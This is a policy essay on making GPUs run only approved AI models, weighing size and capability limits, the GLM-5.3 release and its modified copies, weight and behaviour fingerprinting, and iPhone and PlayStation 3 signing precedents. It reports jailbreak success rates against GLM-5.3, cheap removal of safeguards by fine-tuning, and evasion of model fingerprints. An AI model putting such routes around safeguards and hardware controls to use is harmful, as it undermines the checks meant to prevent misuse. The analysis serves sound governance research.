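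Accepting only original releases would also affect many people. According to Hugging Face (2026), models from individual users and from groups with no clear home country make up about half of downloads from its site. Some of those models are original, but many users publish altered or compressed versions of other people's models. The author recognises that the rule could hold back research and harmless tinkering.

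The 2026 proposal would put the check in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. New GPUs tend to work only with recent versions of CUDA, so by the time a very dangerous open-weight model appears, the GPUs that run it most efficiently would have the check. The proposal acknowledges that people could run the model on older GPUs at a higher cost. The argument is fairly good for a model that needs the newest hardware, but the check would do little about a model that runs well on GPUs people already own.

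CUDA also runs largely on the host computer, so it is a weaker place for a check than firmware. Its one advantage is that software on the host can inspect a complete model before splitting it among several GPUs. A reader of the post suggested building the check into the chip instead, as Apple does in its phones. The author replied with a working prototype, but built it on a confidential-computing feature of AMD's central processors because CUDA's code is not public.

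The author thinks the economic questions are harder than the technical ones, since NVIDIA would be restricting what its customers can do with its products. NVIDIA has publicly opposed kill switches, so it seems unlikely to do this unless a government requires it.

### Which models would need a certificate

As a concession to hobbyists and researchers, the proposal would require certificates only for dangerously powerful models, for example those at or above ASL-3. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defined this level for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

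To exempt weaker models from certification, the GPU has to distinguish them from dangerous ones, but it cannot measure a model's capabilities while loading it. A file without a certificate could be a harmless model that doesn't need one or a dangerous model that failed to get one. If the GPU runs such files, it works as a denylist, and any dangerous model that nobody has tested and listed gets through. If it blocks them, every harmless model needs a certificate showing that it is harmless, which is the full allowlist that the exemption was meant to avoid.

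A size limit would avoid this problem, because software can measure a file. Petrie and colleagues' proposal for a receipt, described earlier, uses a size limit to determine which models need one. But the limit has to count parameters (another word for weights) instead of bytes, so the software also has to know how many bits each parameter takes. Kliukovkin gives file sizes of 2, 14 and 140 GB for models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each. At four bits each, a 140 GB file could hold 280 billion parameters.

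The count also has to cover the whole model. Each of the 16 GPUs that ran Kimi-K2.7-Code, for example, held about as much data as a 20-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. A count of one GPU's share alone would make one of the largest open-weight models look medium-sized.

A size limit that exempts smaller models could spare most users. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads from Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), so even a very low limit would leave most downloads unaffected. However, that figure makes a low limit look less restrictive than it would be, because all-time downloads favour older models and no model from 2026 is in the top 25. People who want a capable assistant at home usually choose a larger model. A graphics card with 24 GB of memory can hold roughly 40 billion parameters at four bits each,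 so a limit of 100 billion would exempt nearly every model a hobbyist can run on one card.

A size limit is weak because smaller models keep improving. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to the Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, whose smaller models came with official instructions and compressed versions for local machines. The Qwen3.5 versions that Liu and Tsai tested had 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, up to about 500 times fewer than the model in NVIDIA's speed test. Gomes argues that such models undermine the assumption that only organisations with a lot of computing power can make meaningful use of open weights.

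Prices show roughly how fast this has happened. Gomes cites Stanford University's AI Index, according to which the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which explains only a factor of two over that period. Smaller models probably explain much of the rest, along with better software and price competition.

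Suppose that a dangerous level of capability takes *D* parameters today, that the number needed halves every *H* years, and that the limit is *L*. The limit then works for about *H* × log₂(*D*/*L*) years. If *D* is 400 billion, *L* is 50 billion and *H* is one year, a model small enough to escape the limit becomes dangerous after three years. If *H* is six months, it takes 18 months. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a limit that looks generous to hobbyists may not last as long as the GPUs that enforce it.

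Regulators often classify models by training computation instead of size. As Gomes explains, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission uses 10²³ as one sign that a model is general-purpose. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of text, so a model with 4 billion parameters and 30 trillion units of training text needs about 7 × 10²³ operations, well above the lower threshold but far below the upper one. Small models can therefore escape a limit on training computation too, and a GPU cannot determine the amount of training computation from the weights.

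A limit based on measured capability would not have to change as models shrink. It could also exempt a very large model that only translates or predicts the weather. But someone would have to measure each model's capability, and the result may be unclear even to the developer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined that the model needed ASL-3 protections, but it applied them because it could not rule that out. An authority testing companies' models would often face the same uncertainty. It would also have to decide whether a tested model's exemption extends to altered copies, which may be more capable than the original.

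| Limit | What it spares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Size: certificate needed above 1 billion parameters | Most downloads, but few of the assistants that hobbyists run | Dangerous models with fewer than 1 billion parameters |
| Size: certificate needed above 100 billion parameters | Nearly everything that fits on a home graphics card | Dangerous models that run on a few GPUs or fewer |
| Capability: untested models run | All hobby and research models that nobody has found dangerous | Dangerous models that nobody has tested |
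| Capability: untested models refused | Only models that somebody has tested and cleared | Dangerous models that pass the tests |

The most workable version of the concession probably combines the two kinds of limit. Models below a fairly high size threshold would run freely, and larger ones would need a certificate, which the authority could give either to an approved release or to one that had tested as harmless. Few organisations can afford to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the authority might be able to examine each new one. Compressed copies would add work, but the authority could sign them without new tests if their makers recorded how they made them.

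This would treat hobbyists much better than researchers. Someone who trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write in a particular style would never notice the check. A university group that studies how safeguards fail in the most capable open-weight models has to alter the very models that need certificates. The group would need either a quick way to get certificates for its experiments or GPUs exempt from the check, which the authority would then have to track.

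The exemption for hobbyists might not last either. As small models became more capable, the authority would have to lower the limit, and models that people had been running freely would then need certificates. The authority could sign the popular ones in advance, but it would probably miss many of the altered versions that individuals had made.

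## A published open-weight model and its modified copies

The 2026 forum post proposes that GPUs accept original releases and refuse altered copies, on the assumption that developers build reasonable safeguards into the models they publish. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, is a counterexample to that assumption. It is also a useful test of approved-model and banned-model lists, because people began publishing modified copies of it within days.

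### The release and what the testers found

Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because it thought the model was highly capable of finding and exploiting security flaws. It published them three days early, on 25 August, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release by the technology company noze.

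The Hugging Face download page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists 753 billion parameters in 141 files, which take up about 756 GB. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, have enough memory to hold the whole model. At four bits per weight, the model would need about 380 GB and would fit on eight H100s.

Anyone can download the files without permission. The page showed 94,403 downloads on 2 September, according to noze, though one user can download a model many times. The licence is close to the MIT licence, a short and very permissive licence common in open-source software, and it explicitly allows people to train the model further and sell the result. noze found one added condition, which affects only a handful of very large firms. A company that hosts models for others and has revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months must pass a security review by Zhipu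 before using the model commercially.

In an assessment published on 17 September, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had put the cyber abilities of Zhipu's previous model level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

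Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits (working attacks on a security flaw) without human help. They compare it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders five months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They add that defenders can also use the model's cyber capabilities.

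Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has some interest in drawing that contrast, but Zhipu's own figures are consistent with it on capability. *GLM-5.3-GGUF*, by Coder40-95, republishes Zhipu's model description, in which GLM-5.3 solves 130 of 869 exploit-building tasks within the longer of two time limits, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. The best American model in the description's table solves 293, so GLM-5.3 was still well behind the frontier on this test.

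### A few thousand dollars

On 20 November the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models, which discusses both assessments. The committees estimate that, because the weights are public, someone can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars of compute.

If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, $3,000 pays for 16 of them for about two and a half days. A training run of that size would use well under 10²² operations, the level at which the draft treaty would start to require approval.

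For the estimated few thousand dollars, an attacker can make a model more dangerous and, in doing so, change its hash so that it no longer matches an exact-hash denylist. With an allowlist, the chip would still not run that copy, so the attacker would have to find a chip without the allowlist or defeat the check on one that has it.

For GLM-5.3, though, the cost of removing safeguards may not matter much. If simple techniques already get past them most of the time, many attackers have no reason to alter the weights. The forum post's rule would not stop these attackers, because the GPU would accept Zhipu's original release. An authority would have to judge the release itself, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

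### What users change

People modify open-weight models mostly to make them cheaper to run or better at one task. Hugging Face lists 27 compressed versions of GLM-5.3, according to Atomic Chat's *How to Run GLM-5.3 Locally*. Zhipu also published a second edition with 16-bit weights, and L-Alchemyst's *GLM-5.3-GGUF* page shows 13 compressed versions of what appears to be that edition. That makes about 40 public derivatives, counting only compressed versions. Many of these are collections of several files, and the count excludes copies that people keep on their own disks.

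**Renaming** does not change a model's weights. The committees complain that a company can rename a model and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. A hash solves this problem because it depends on a file's contents, not its name. For example, Coder40-95's collection appears to consist of files made by Unsloth, a company that compresses models, and uploaded under a different account. If the files are identical, one denylist entry per file covers both accounts.

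**Conversion to another format** repackages the weights so that different software can read them. The file's hash changes even if every number stays the same. An authority could avoid this by hashing the numbers, in a fixed order, instead of the file, but many conversions also change how the numbers are stored. Zhipu's two editions of GLM-5.3 hold nearly the same model at 8 and 16 bits, so a denylist would have needed two entries on the day of release.

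**Compression** rounds the weights. GLM-5.3 is a "mixture of experts": it contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each piece of text. Atomic Chat first converted the original, then ran sample texts through it to measure which weights mattered most. It kept more bits for the router and for the expert that every text passes through, and compressed the other experts harder. Another publisher using different sample texts would get a different file from the same original.

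**Fine-tuning** is further training, usually on much less data than the original training. It typically changes many weights by a small amount each.

**An adapter** is a separate file that adjusts the model while it runs. The user trains two small tables, *A* and *B*, and the chip computes with *W* + *BA* in place of the model's original table of weights, *W*. The original file stays unchanged on the disk. If *W* has 6,000 rows and columns, it holds 36 million numbers. With *B* 16 columns wide and *A* 16 rows high, the adapter holds 192,000 numbers, about half a percent as many.

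**Merging** averages the weights of two models, for example α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂, where α is the first model's share. It generally works only if the models have the same architecture, and works best if both are derived from the same original model.

**Training on outputs**, or distillation, means collecting a model's answers and training another model to imitate them. The new model can have a different size and architecture and need not contain any of the original's weights. The committees accuse major Chinese developers of using distillation from American models to build up their own models' abilities.

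The table shows what each kind of list would allow or block, assuming that GLM-5.3 is on the denylist but not the allowlist, every chip carries the list, and nobody is trying to disguise the model.

| Change to GLM-5.3 | Exact-hash denylist | Similarity denylist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Refuses: same hash | Refuses: same weights | Refuses: no signature |
| Format conversion | Usually runs: new hash | Refuses: nearly the same weights | Refuses: no signature |
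| Compression | Runs: rounding changes the hash | Usually refuses: rounding errors are small | Refuses: no signature |
| Fine-tuning | Runs: training changes the hash | Usually refuses: most weights move little | Refuses: no signature |
| Separate adapter | Refuses: the original file is still there | Refuses: the original weights are still there | Refuses: neither file has a signature |
| Merging | Runs: averaging changes the hash | Depends on GLM-5.3's share and on the threshold | Refuses: no signature |
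| New model trained on its outputs | Runs: a different model | Runs if the list compares weights; may refuse if it compares behaviour | Refuses: no signature |

The allowlist result is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on where a model came from. For the same reason, the allowlist would block a harmless model unrelated to GLM-5.3.

The adapter row would be different if GLM-5.3 were an approved model. The original file would have a valid signature, and a chip that checked only that file would run it with any adapter, including one that removed the safeguards. An allowlist therefore has to require signatures for adapters too, and the chip has to recognise an adapter as part of the model. Recognising adapters is difficult because firmware already has trouble telling weights from other data.

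### Recognising a derivative by its weights

Cosine similarity, *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖), is the usual way to compare two sets of weights *u* and *v*. It is 1 when the two are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For two unrelated sets of *n* weights, it is typically about 1/√*n*. For a copy with random errors of relative size *e*, it is about 1/√(1 + *e*²).

With errors of 10%, which would be fairly rough compression, the similarity is still 0.995. Two unrelated tables of 36 million weights would have a similarity of about 0.0002 by chance. The gap is so wide that a chip would need to store only a sample of each banned model's weights. With a sample of 10,000 weights, the chance similarity would rise to only 0.01. Each sample would take about 20 kilobytes at 16 bits per weight, so samples of a thousand banned models would take 20 megabytes.

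Experiments on real models support the basic idea. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models. Its tests identified every related pair and remained effective after long fine-tuning. If the method's assumptions about training hold, the tests also produce exact p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were unrelated), so an authority could choose the rate of false matches in advance.

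Those assumptions fail if somebody changes the model's arrangement or disguises it. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test, which compares the models' internal activity. It traced parts of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, to the larger model that Meta had cut down to make it. This test lacks the first test's guarantee about false matches. Also, 21 models are few compared with the million or more that might need sorting for a list.

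Matches between related models may be a bigger problem than false matches between unrelated ones. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributes all of the improvement to later training. A list that recognised GLM-5.3 by its weights would therefore probably also match GLM-5.2 and everything that people had made from it since June. These models do share an ancestry, but it would be wrong to treat them as equally dangerous, since GLM-5.2 solved less than a third as many of the exploit tasks.

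It might be possible to tell copies of GLM-5.2 from copies of GLM-5.3 by looking only at how the weights changed between the two models. Suppose the later training moved the weights by 1% and compression adds errors of 10%. The difference between a compressed copy of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 would then have a similarity of about 0.1 to the original difference between the models. For a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, the similarity would be near zero. A value of 0.1 is low, but on a large table of weights it is hundreds of times what chance would produce. On a sample of 10,000 weights it is only about ten times that level, so the chip would need a larger sample to keep the same margin. Further fine-tuning would make the copies harder to tell apart, and so would merging the two models, because a half-and-half merge doesn't clearly belong to either.

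### Recognising a derivative by its behaviour

Comparing models' outputs instead of their weights makes it possible to test a model without its file. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, did this with more than 600 models of 30 million to 4 billion parameters. They checked whether a suspect model's outputs resembled a possible parent's more closely than unrelated models' outputs did. Their test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives.

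These results are good for settling a licence dispute but would be poor for an automatic ban, because the share of correct flags depends on how many of the tested models are derivatives. If 1,000 out of a million models descend from a banned one, and a tester catches 85% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (an invented figure), it would flag 850 derivatives and 9,990 unrelated models. More than nine in ten of the flags would be wrong. GLM-5.3 is also nearly 190 times the size of the largest model in the study, so the results may not carry over to it.

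Another disadvantage of a behavioural test is that the chip must run a model before it can check whether the model is allowed. If Chinese developers trained on the outputs of American models, as the committees say, such a test might also classify two models as related when they share no weights and their developers have no connection.

All of these figures are for derivatives that nobody had tried to hide. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten recent schemes for proving who owns a model against a dishonest operator who wants to avoid recognition. They got past all ten while keeping the models useful. The schemes were designed for ownership claims and not for chips, so the result doesn't show that comparing weights would fail in the same way. But it suggests that detection rates for innocent changes are a poor guide to rates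 for changes meant to avoid detection, and a denylist matters mostly because some people would try to evade it.

Similarity matching is probably more practical in the authority's laboratory. Its staff could search public sites for models related to a banned one, check doubtful matches by hand, and send chips the exact hashes of the files they decided to ban. This would keep false matches low and would have covered the 40 or so public versions of GLM-5.3 with little effort, but it would miss any copy that its maker never published.

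### When the entry arrives

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came 23 days after Zhipu published the weights, compared with 22 days for GLM-5.2. A ban on the day of the GLM-5.3 assessment would have been quick for a regulator, but noze had already found several compressed copies on 2 September, when the download counter stood above 94,000. The House committees' report came 87 days after the release.

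A chip that receives a late ban-list entry will still refuse the banned file the next time somebody tries to load it, even if the owner downloaded the file months before. Until the chip receives the entry, though, people can use the model freely and make altered copies, each of which needs its own entry on an exact-hash list.

Zhipu's warning in August didn't help much with this, because nobody outside the company had the file they needed to compute the hash. The authority could have prepared the entry in advance only if Zhipu had handed over the weights. A similarity list would have had a better chance of working. If GLM-5.2 had been on it, chips would probably have recognised GLM-5.3 on the day it appeared, but that would have required banning a considerably less capable model.

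Choosing which models to ban also takes foresight. When the investigation began, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as examples of the developers concerned. Seven months later, the most worrying model in the committees' report came from Zhipu, which was not among those examples. The committees also describe break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A denylist that contained only the most cyber-capable model would not have affected those break-ins.

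An allowlist requires no such foresight. Chips with one would have blocked GLM-5.3 and every derivative on 25 August, without anyone having to assess the model. The block would have lasted until the authority decided to sign it. A mistake in that decision would have affected only a model that someone had at least examined.

But this advantage applies only to chips that carry the list. GLM-5.3 came with instructions for Huawei's Ascend chips from the start, as noze notes, so a rule in the firmware of American GPUs would have left a documented alternative. L-Alchemyst gives instructions for running a compressed version on a CPU alone. This is slow and needs a lot of memory, but GPU firmware can't block it. Every GPU sold before the list existed would also run the model at full speed.

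For weights that are already public, the choice of list matters less than the number of chips that enforce it. If 30% of the machines able to run GLM-5.3 enforced an allowlist perfectly, the model would still run on the other 70%, and the people who most wanted to use it would have the strongest reason to find one of those machines. An exact-hash denylist on the same 30% would be less effective because it would let altered copies through, but the choice between the two lists would only affect that 30% of machines.

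### Airbnb's customised models

The committees also looked at harmless uses of Chinese models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the Cursor coding tool. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies were using open-weight models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The committees object to the dependence on China, but a model that helps a guest change a booking is very different from one that builds exploits.

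Whether a denylist would block Airbnb's models depends on how Airbnb customised them and how the denylist matches files, not on whether the models are dangerous. Suppose the authority banned one of the original Qwen files. If Airbnb had fine-tuned the whole model, its file would have a new hash, and an exact-hash denylist would not block it. If Airbnb had put the same customisation in an adapter, the chip would still have to load the banned original file and would block it. A similarity denylist would probably block both versions, since both descend from Qwen.

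An allowlist would also refuse both until the authority signed them, even if it had approved the original Qwen and had no concerns about Airbnb. The company would have to submit either its weights, which it may regard as a trade secret, or only a hash, which gives the authority nothing to test. It would have to do this again after each round of training. A company that customised five models and retrained each of them monthly would need 60 signatures a year. A thousand such companies would need 60,000, but an authority that tested ten models a day could handle only 3,650.

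The authority could relieve this by letting companies like Airbnb sign their own derivatives of approved models. This might work reasonably well for large firms, because a well-known company that can be traced has something to lose if it signs a dangerous model. It would help a start-up or a university laboratory less, and each additional signing key would be another that someone could steal. The committees recommend a bill of materials, which records the AI models a product contains. This would help with the paperwork, because the authority could at least see which original each customised model came from.

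The committees estimate that replacing a model's derivatives can take months of work, and they present this as a reason to avoid Chinese models. It is equally a reason for an authority to give notice before a list takes effect. If chips stopped running Qwen without notice, Airbnb's customer service would be interrupted immediately, but someone who had downloaded GLM-5.3 to attack a bank could keep using it on an older machine.

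## iPhones and the PlayStation 3: devices that run only signed programs

Nobody has yet enforced a model list on an AI chip, but phones and games consoles have restricted which programs can run for almost two decades. Apple's iPhone runs only programs whose signatures trace back to Apple. Sony's PlayStation 3 (PS3), released in 2006, applied a similar rule to games but let owners install a second operating system until Sony withdrew the option. Both are allowlists on devices that the public owns and can take apart, so they are a fair test of how long such a list lasts and how it burdens users.

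### How an iPhone decides what to run

Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a chain of checks that begins in the chip:

1. When the owner turns the phone on, its processor runs the Boot ROM, a program that Apple fixes into the chip during manufacture. The Boot ROM contains Apple's public key.
2. The Boot ROM uses that key to check Apple's signature on iBoot, the program that loads the operating system.
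3. iBoot checks the signature on the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts it.

The kernel then controls which apps may run. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* says that all executable code must be signed with a certificate issued by Apple. According to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*, while an app is running, the phone also checks each block of code as it loads into memory, in case the code has changed since installation.

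A developer who wants to install their own program on an iPhone has to join Apple's developer programme. Apple verifies the person's or company's real-world identity before issuing a certificate. The developer can then sign the app and submit it to the App Store, where Apple reviews it before offering it to the public.

Companies can apply to a separate Apple programme for apps that only their own staff will use. These apps skip the App Store, but the phone checks with Apple the first time someone opens one, and Apple can block it. An AI authority that let companies like Airbnb sign their own customised models could keep the same power to block those models.

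### Nine million submissions a year

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 app submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. In 2024 it reviewed 7,771,599 and rejected 1,931,400, about 25%, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. The 2025 total is about 25,000 submissions a day. At that rate, an authority could review the worked example's million models in 40 days instead of 274 years.

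But Apple's reviewers answer much easier questions than reviewers of AI models would. Nearly two thirds of the rejections cited performance rules, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished features, and only about 7% cited safety. A reviewer may notice a crash within minutes, but finding out whether a model can build a working cyberattack takes far longer, and the answer is less certain.

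Some apps also become harmful after they are approved. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or tools and then changed to defraud people, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions*. A model with fixed weights cannot change this way after approval, but it may well have an ability that the testers missed.

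For honest developers, a rejection often means a delay. Apple later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected. Removals are much harder to reverse. In 2025, developers filed 26,305 appeals against removals, and Apple restored 423 apps. Apple says most of these appeals come from developers whose apps it removed for fraud or illegality, which is plausible, but Apple both made the decisions and heard the appeals.

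The power to approve programs also gets used for other purposes. Apple cited its business rules in 283,820 rejections, and it removed 2,045 apps at the demand of governments, including 1,213 at Russia's request. Those apps stayed available in other countries. An authority that could stop a model from running on every new AI chip would probably receive similar demands, including some that have little to do with safety.

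### Other stores, the same signature

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for very large technology platforms, forced Apple to allow other app stores. Apple (2024) announced that EU users would get the new options that March, and warned that these would bring unavoidable new threats to privacy and security. Developers in the EU can now sell apps through a rival store or from their own websites.

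In the EU, apps sold outside the App Store still need Apple's signature. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes a baseline review called notarization, which every app must pass wherever its developer sells it. The review checks for malware, serious fraud and apps that don't work as promised, but doesn't apply the App Store's rules on content and commerce. Apple then signs the app. If Apple later finds known malware in an app, it can stop installed copies from opening, so the iPhone also has a small denylist alongside its allowlist.

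In August 2026, Apple (2026) announced terms that it said settled its remaining disagreements with the European Commission over app distribution. From 1 October, more kinds of organisation could run an app store, including non-profits and companies with venture funding, and Apple would take 5% of digital sales made outside its own store. The software developer Tsai (2026), in *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*, thought the EU had been tricked or had surrendered. One commenter he quotes argues that the law entitles developers to reach users without any contract with Apple.

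The European arrangement is in one way a good model for AI, because it separates a narrow safety check from an app store's wider preferences. An authority that approved AI models could likewise limit itself to the safety check. But adding more app stores didn't give anyone else the power to sign apps, which only Apple still has.

### How well the iPhone's restriction has held

Jailbreaking means removing the restriction so that the phone runs programs Apple has not approved. It started with the first iPhone in 2007, when Apple offered no way to install third-party programs. MacTechNews' *Erster Jailbreak für iOS 26 erschienen* says that jailbreaking has since lost much of its importance, partly because Apple improved the phone's security and partly because the App Store gave people most of what they wanted. The second reason is encouraging for allowlists, since a broad list leaves few people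 with a motive to break it. A broad list helps less with dangerous models, because someone who wants a model that builds exploits will not settle for an approved one that refuses.

The record for 2026 differs sharply between old phones and new ones. (iOS is the iPhone's operating system, and Apple numbers its chips in order, so an A12 is older than an A17.)

| Date | What happened | Available to ordinary owners? |
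|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Researchers published a flaw in the Boot ROM of A12 and A13 chips | Technical details only |
| August 2026 | First public jailbreak of iOS 26, for A12 and A13 phones | Yes |
| October 2026 | A security team, Calif, jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro, and the jailbreak survived a restart | No |
| October 2026 | Calif jailbroke the new iPhone Duo on launch day | No |
| November 2026 | Calif showed a jailbroken iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, Apple's strictest security setting | No |

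The public tool came out 326 days after iOS 26 and works with only the two earliest versions of that system, according to TechSpot's *A jailbreak for iOS 26 is finally here, 326 days after launch*. On phones with A14 to A17 chips, it works only up to iOS 17.3.1, which Apple released in early 2024, and it doesn't support newer chips. An owner who buys a recent iPhone and keeps it updated therefore seems to have no public way around the restriction.

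Expert teams have done much better. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* reports that the October demonstration was the first since iOS 9, released in 2015, to survive a restart. Calif needed only hours with the iPhone Duo but had released no tool, according to GadgetBond's *iPhone Duo jailbroken just hours after release*. AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo’da iOS 27.1 jailbreak’ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026) adds that Calif did not plan to release one and that iOS 27.2 would close the flaws. Ten days later, Calif posted a video in which a phone it had already jailbroken appeared to stay jailbroken after installing iOS 27.2, according to MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026). If that holds up, an update can block new jailbreaks without relocking devices that are already jailbroken. Inspectors who checked only an AI chip's firmware version might then mistake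 an unlocked chip for a secure one.

Mendes (2026) explains in *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* that no update can fix the flaw in the older phones' Boot ROM, because the Boot ROM cannot change after manufacture. Apple first sold the A12 in 2018, so nearly eight years passed before the flaw became public. Many data centre GPUs are retired sooner than that, but a similar flaw in a GPU's Boot ROM would leave every chip of that generation open to attack for as long as it worked.

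The iPhone's list therefore holds up well against ordinary owners, at least on new phones, but poorly against a skilled team, even for a single day. The earlier estimate of the cost of unlocking AI chips suggested a similar divide between individuals and well-funded groups.

### Linux on the PlayStation 3

The PS3 was less restrictive at first. Its Other OS option let owners install a second operating system, usually Linux, which is free and runs any program the user chooses. In 2007 Phil Harrison, then a senior Sony executive, said he fully supported people developing games at home with powerful tools, according to Siliconera.

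Few owners used the option, but some used it for serious work. The console was cheap for its computing power, so researchers linked dozens or hundreds together. Readers who commented on Sony's later announcement mentioned a US Air Force cluster that combined radar images into sharper ones, and a group of 200 consoles that researchers had used to expose a weakness in website security.

Sony left Other OS out of the slimmer PS3 that it launched in September 2009. OSNews (2010) noted that Sony had said owners of the original model would keep the option, only weeks before removing it from that model too. PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) announced on 28 March 2010 that an update on 1 April would disable Other OS because of "security concerns". Siliconera thought these concerns probably referred to George Hotz, who had recently hacked the console and was already known for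 unlocking the iPhone.

Owners who declined the update lost access to Sony's online network, including online play, and to any new game or Blu-ray film that required the new firmware. Those who installed it lost Linux and access to the files they had stored with it. A research cluster that never went online could stay on the old firmware, but its operators could not add the consoles then on sale, because those had no Linux option.

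Hotz restored the option within days, through modified firmware for consoles that had not yet updated. OSNews quotes him warning Sony that it was potentially turning more than 100,000 legitimate users into "hackers". His number is a guess, and Threatpost's *March, 2010* describes Linux users as a tiny fraction of the PS3's millions of owners. But he was right that removing a permitted use gives the people who relied on it a reason to attack the restriction. On the PS3, many of those people were unusually capable.

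### The signing key

In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed at a conference in Berlin that Sony had made a mistake in producing its signatures, which let outsiders work out private keys. In January 2011 Hotz published a key from near the top of the console's chain of trust. People could then sign their own programs, and the consoles would accept them as Sony's.

The group suggested that the PS3's security went unbroken for so long partly because Linux gave skilled owners little reason to attack it. The dates only partly support this explanation, since Hotz announced his first attack in January 2010, before Sony removed Linux support from the original model.

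The discs and updates that Sony sent to customers contained enough information to work out its private keys, so nobody had to break into the company to get them. An error in the software that makes the signatures could likewise expose an AI authority's private key, even if the authority kept the key locked in a vault.

A compromised signing key is difficult to replace, because a device that rejects the old key also rejects everything the maker legitimately signed with it. Sony could not re-sign a game on a disc sold in 2008. An authority that approves AI models would have a somewhat easier task, since a model's signature can be a small separate file, and making new signatures for 2,000 approved models would take little work. But owners who wanted to run banned models would avoid the update that made their chips reject the old key, as they would any update that revokes approvals.

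### What the owners got back

American buyers sued Sony in 2010. The two sides thought about 10 million owners might be affected, according to Fortune (2016). A judge rejected their first settlement in January 2017, partly because so few people had filed claims. On 8 June 2018, more than eight years after the update, the court approved a second settlement, worth $3.75 million according to Courthouse News (2018).

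The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California awarded $1.25 million of the settlement to the lawyers and $3,500 to each of the five named plaintiffs (*In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*, 2018). Other owners could claim $65. Before administrative costs, the remaining money would have paid about 38,000 of them in full, less than 0.4% of the estimated 10 million. An appeal in July 2018 delayed the payments, according to an update to Tassin (2017). Sony denied any wrongdoing, and the settlement did not resolve whether a company may remove a feature it has sold.

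The settlement covered only people who had bought a console for personal, family or household use, so a laboratory that had built a cluster of them could not claim.

A GPU manufacturer that added a model list through a firmware update would take away something buyers had paid for, on hardware that costs far more than a console. Owners could refuse the update, as PS3 owners could, but if new drivers required it, they would gradually lose access to new software. Including the list only on new chips, and disclosing it before the sale, would avoid most of this unfairness but leave every existing chip without a list.

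### Can a computer refuse only some programs?

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, made the general objection to such restrictions in a December 2011 talk in Berlin, *The Coming War on General Computation*. A general-purpose computer can run any program that somebody can write, and nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those a regulator or film studio dislikes. He argued that the nearest substitute is a computer that monitors its owner and overrides their commands, and that this works only as long as the owner cannot find or remove the monitoring component. He saw copyright as the first dispute of this kind and expected other industries and regulators to demand similar restrictions.

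The usual reply is that owners choose to accept such limits because they benefit from them, so the limits don't work against owners in any troubling sense. Apple says that reviewing apps and identifying developers protects users from malicious software. Hundreds of millions of people use its store every week, and most probably don't want to judge for themselves whether an app is safe.

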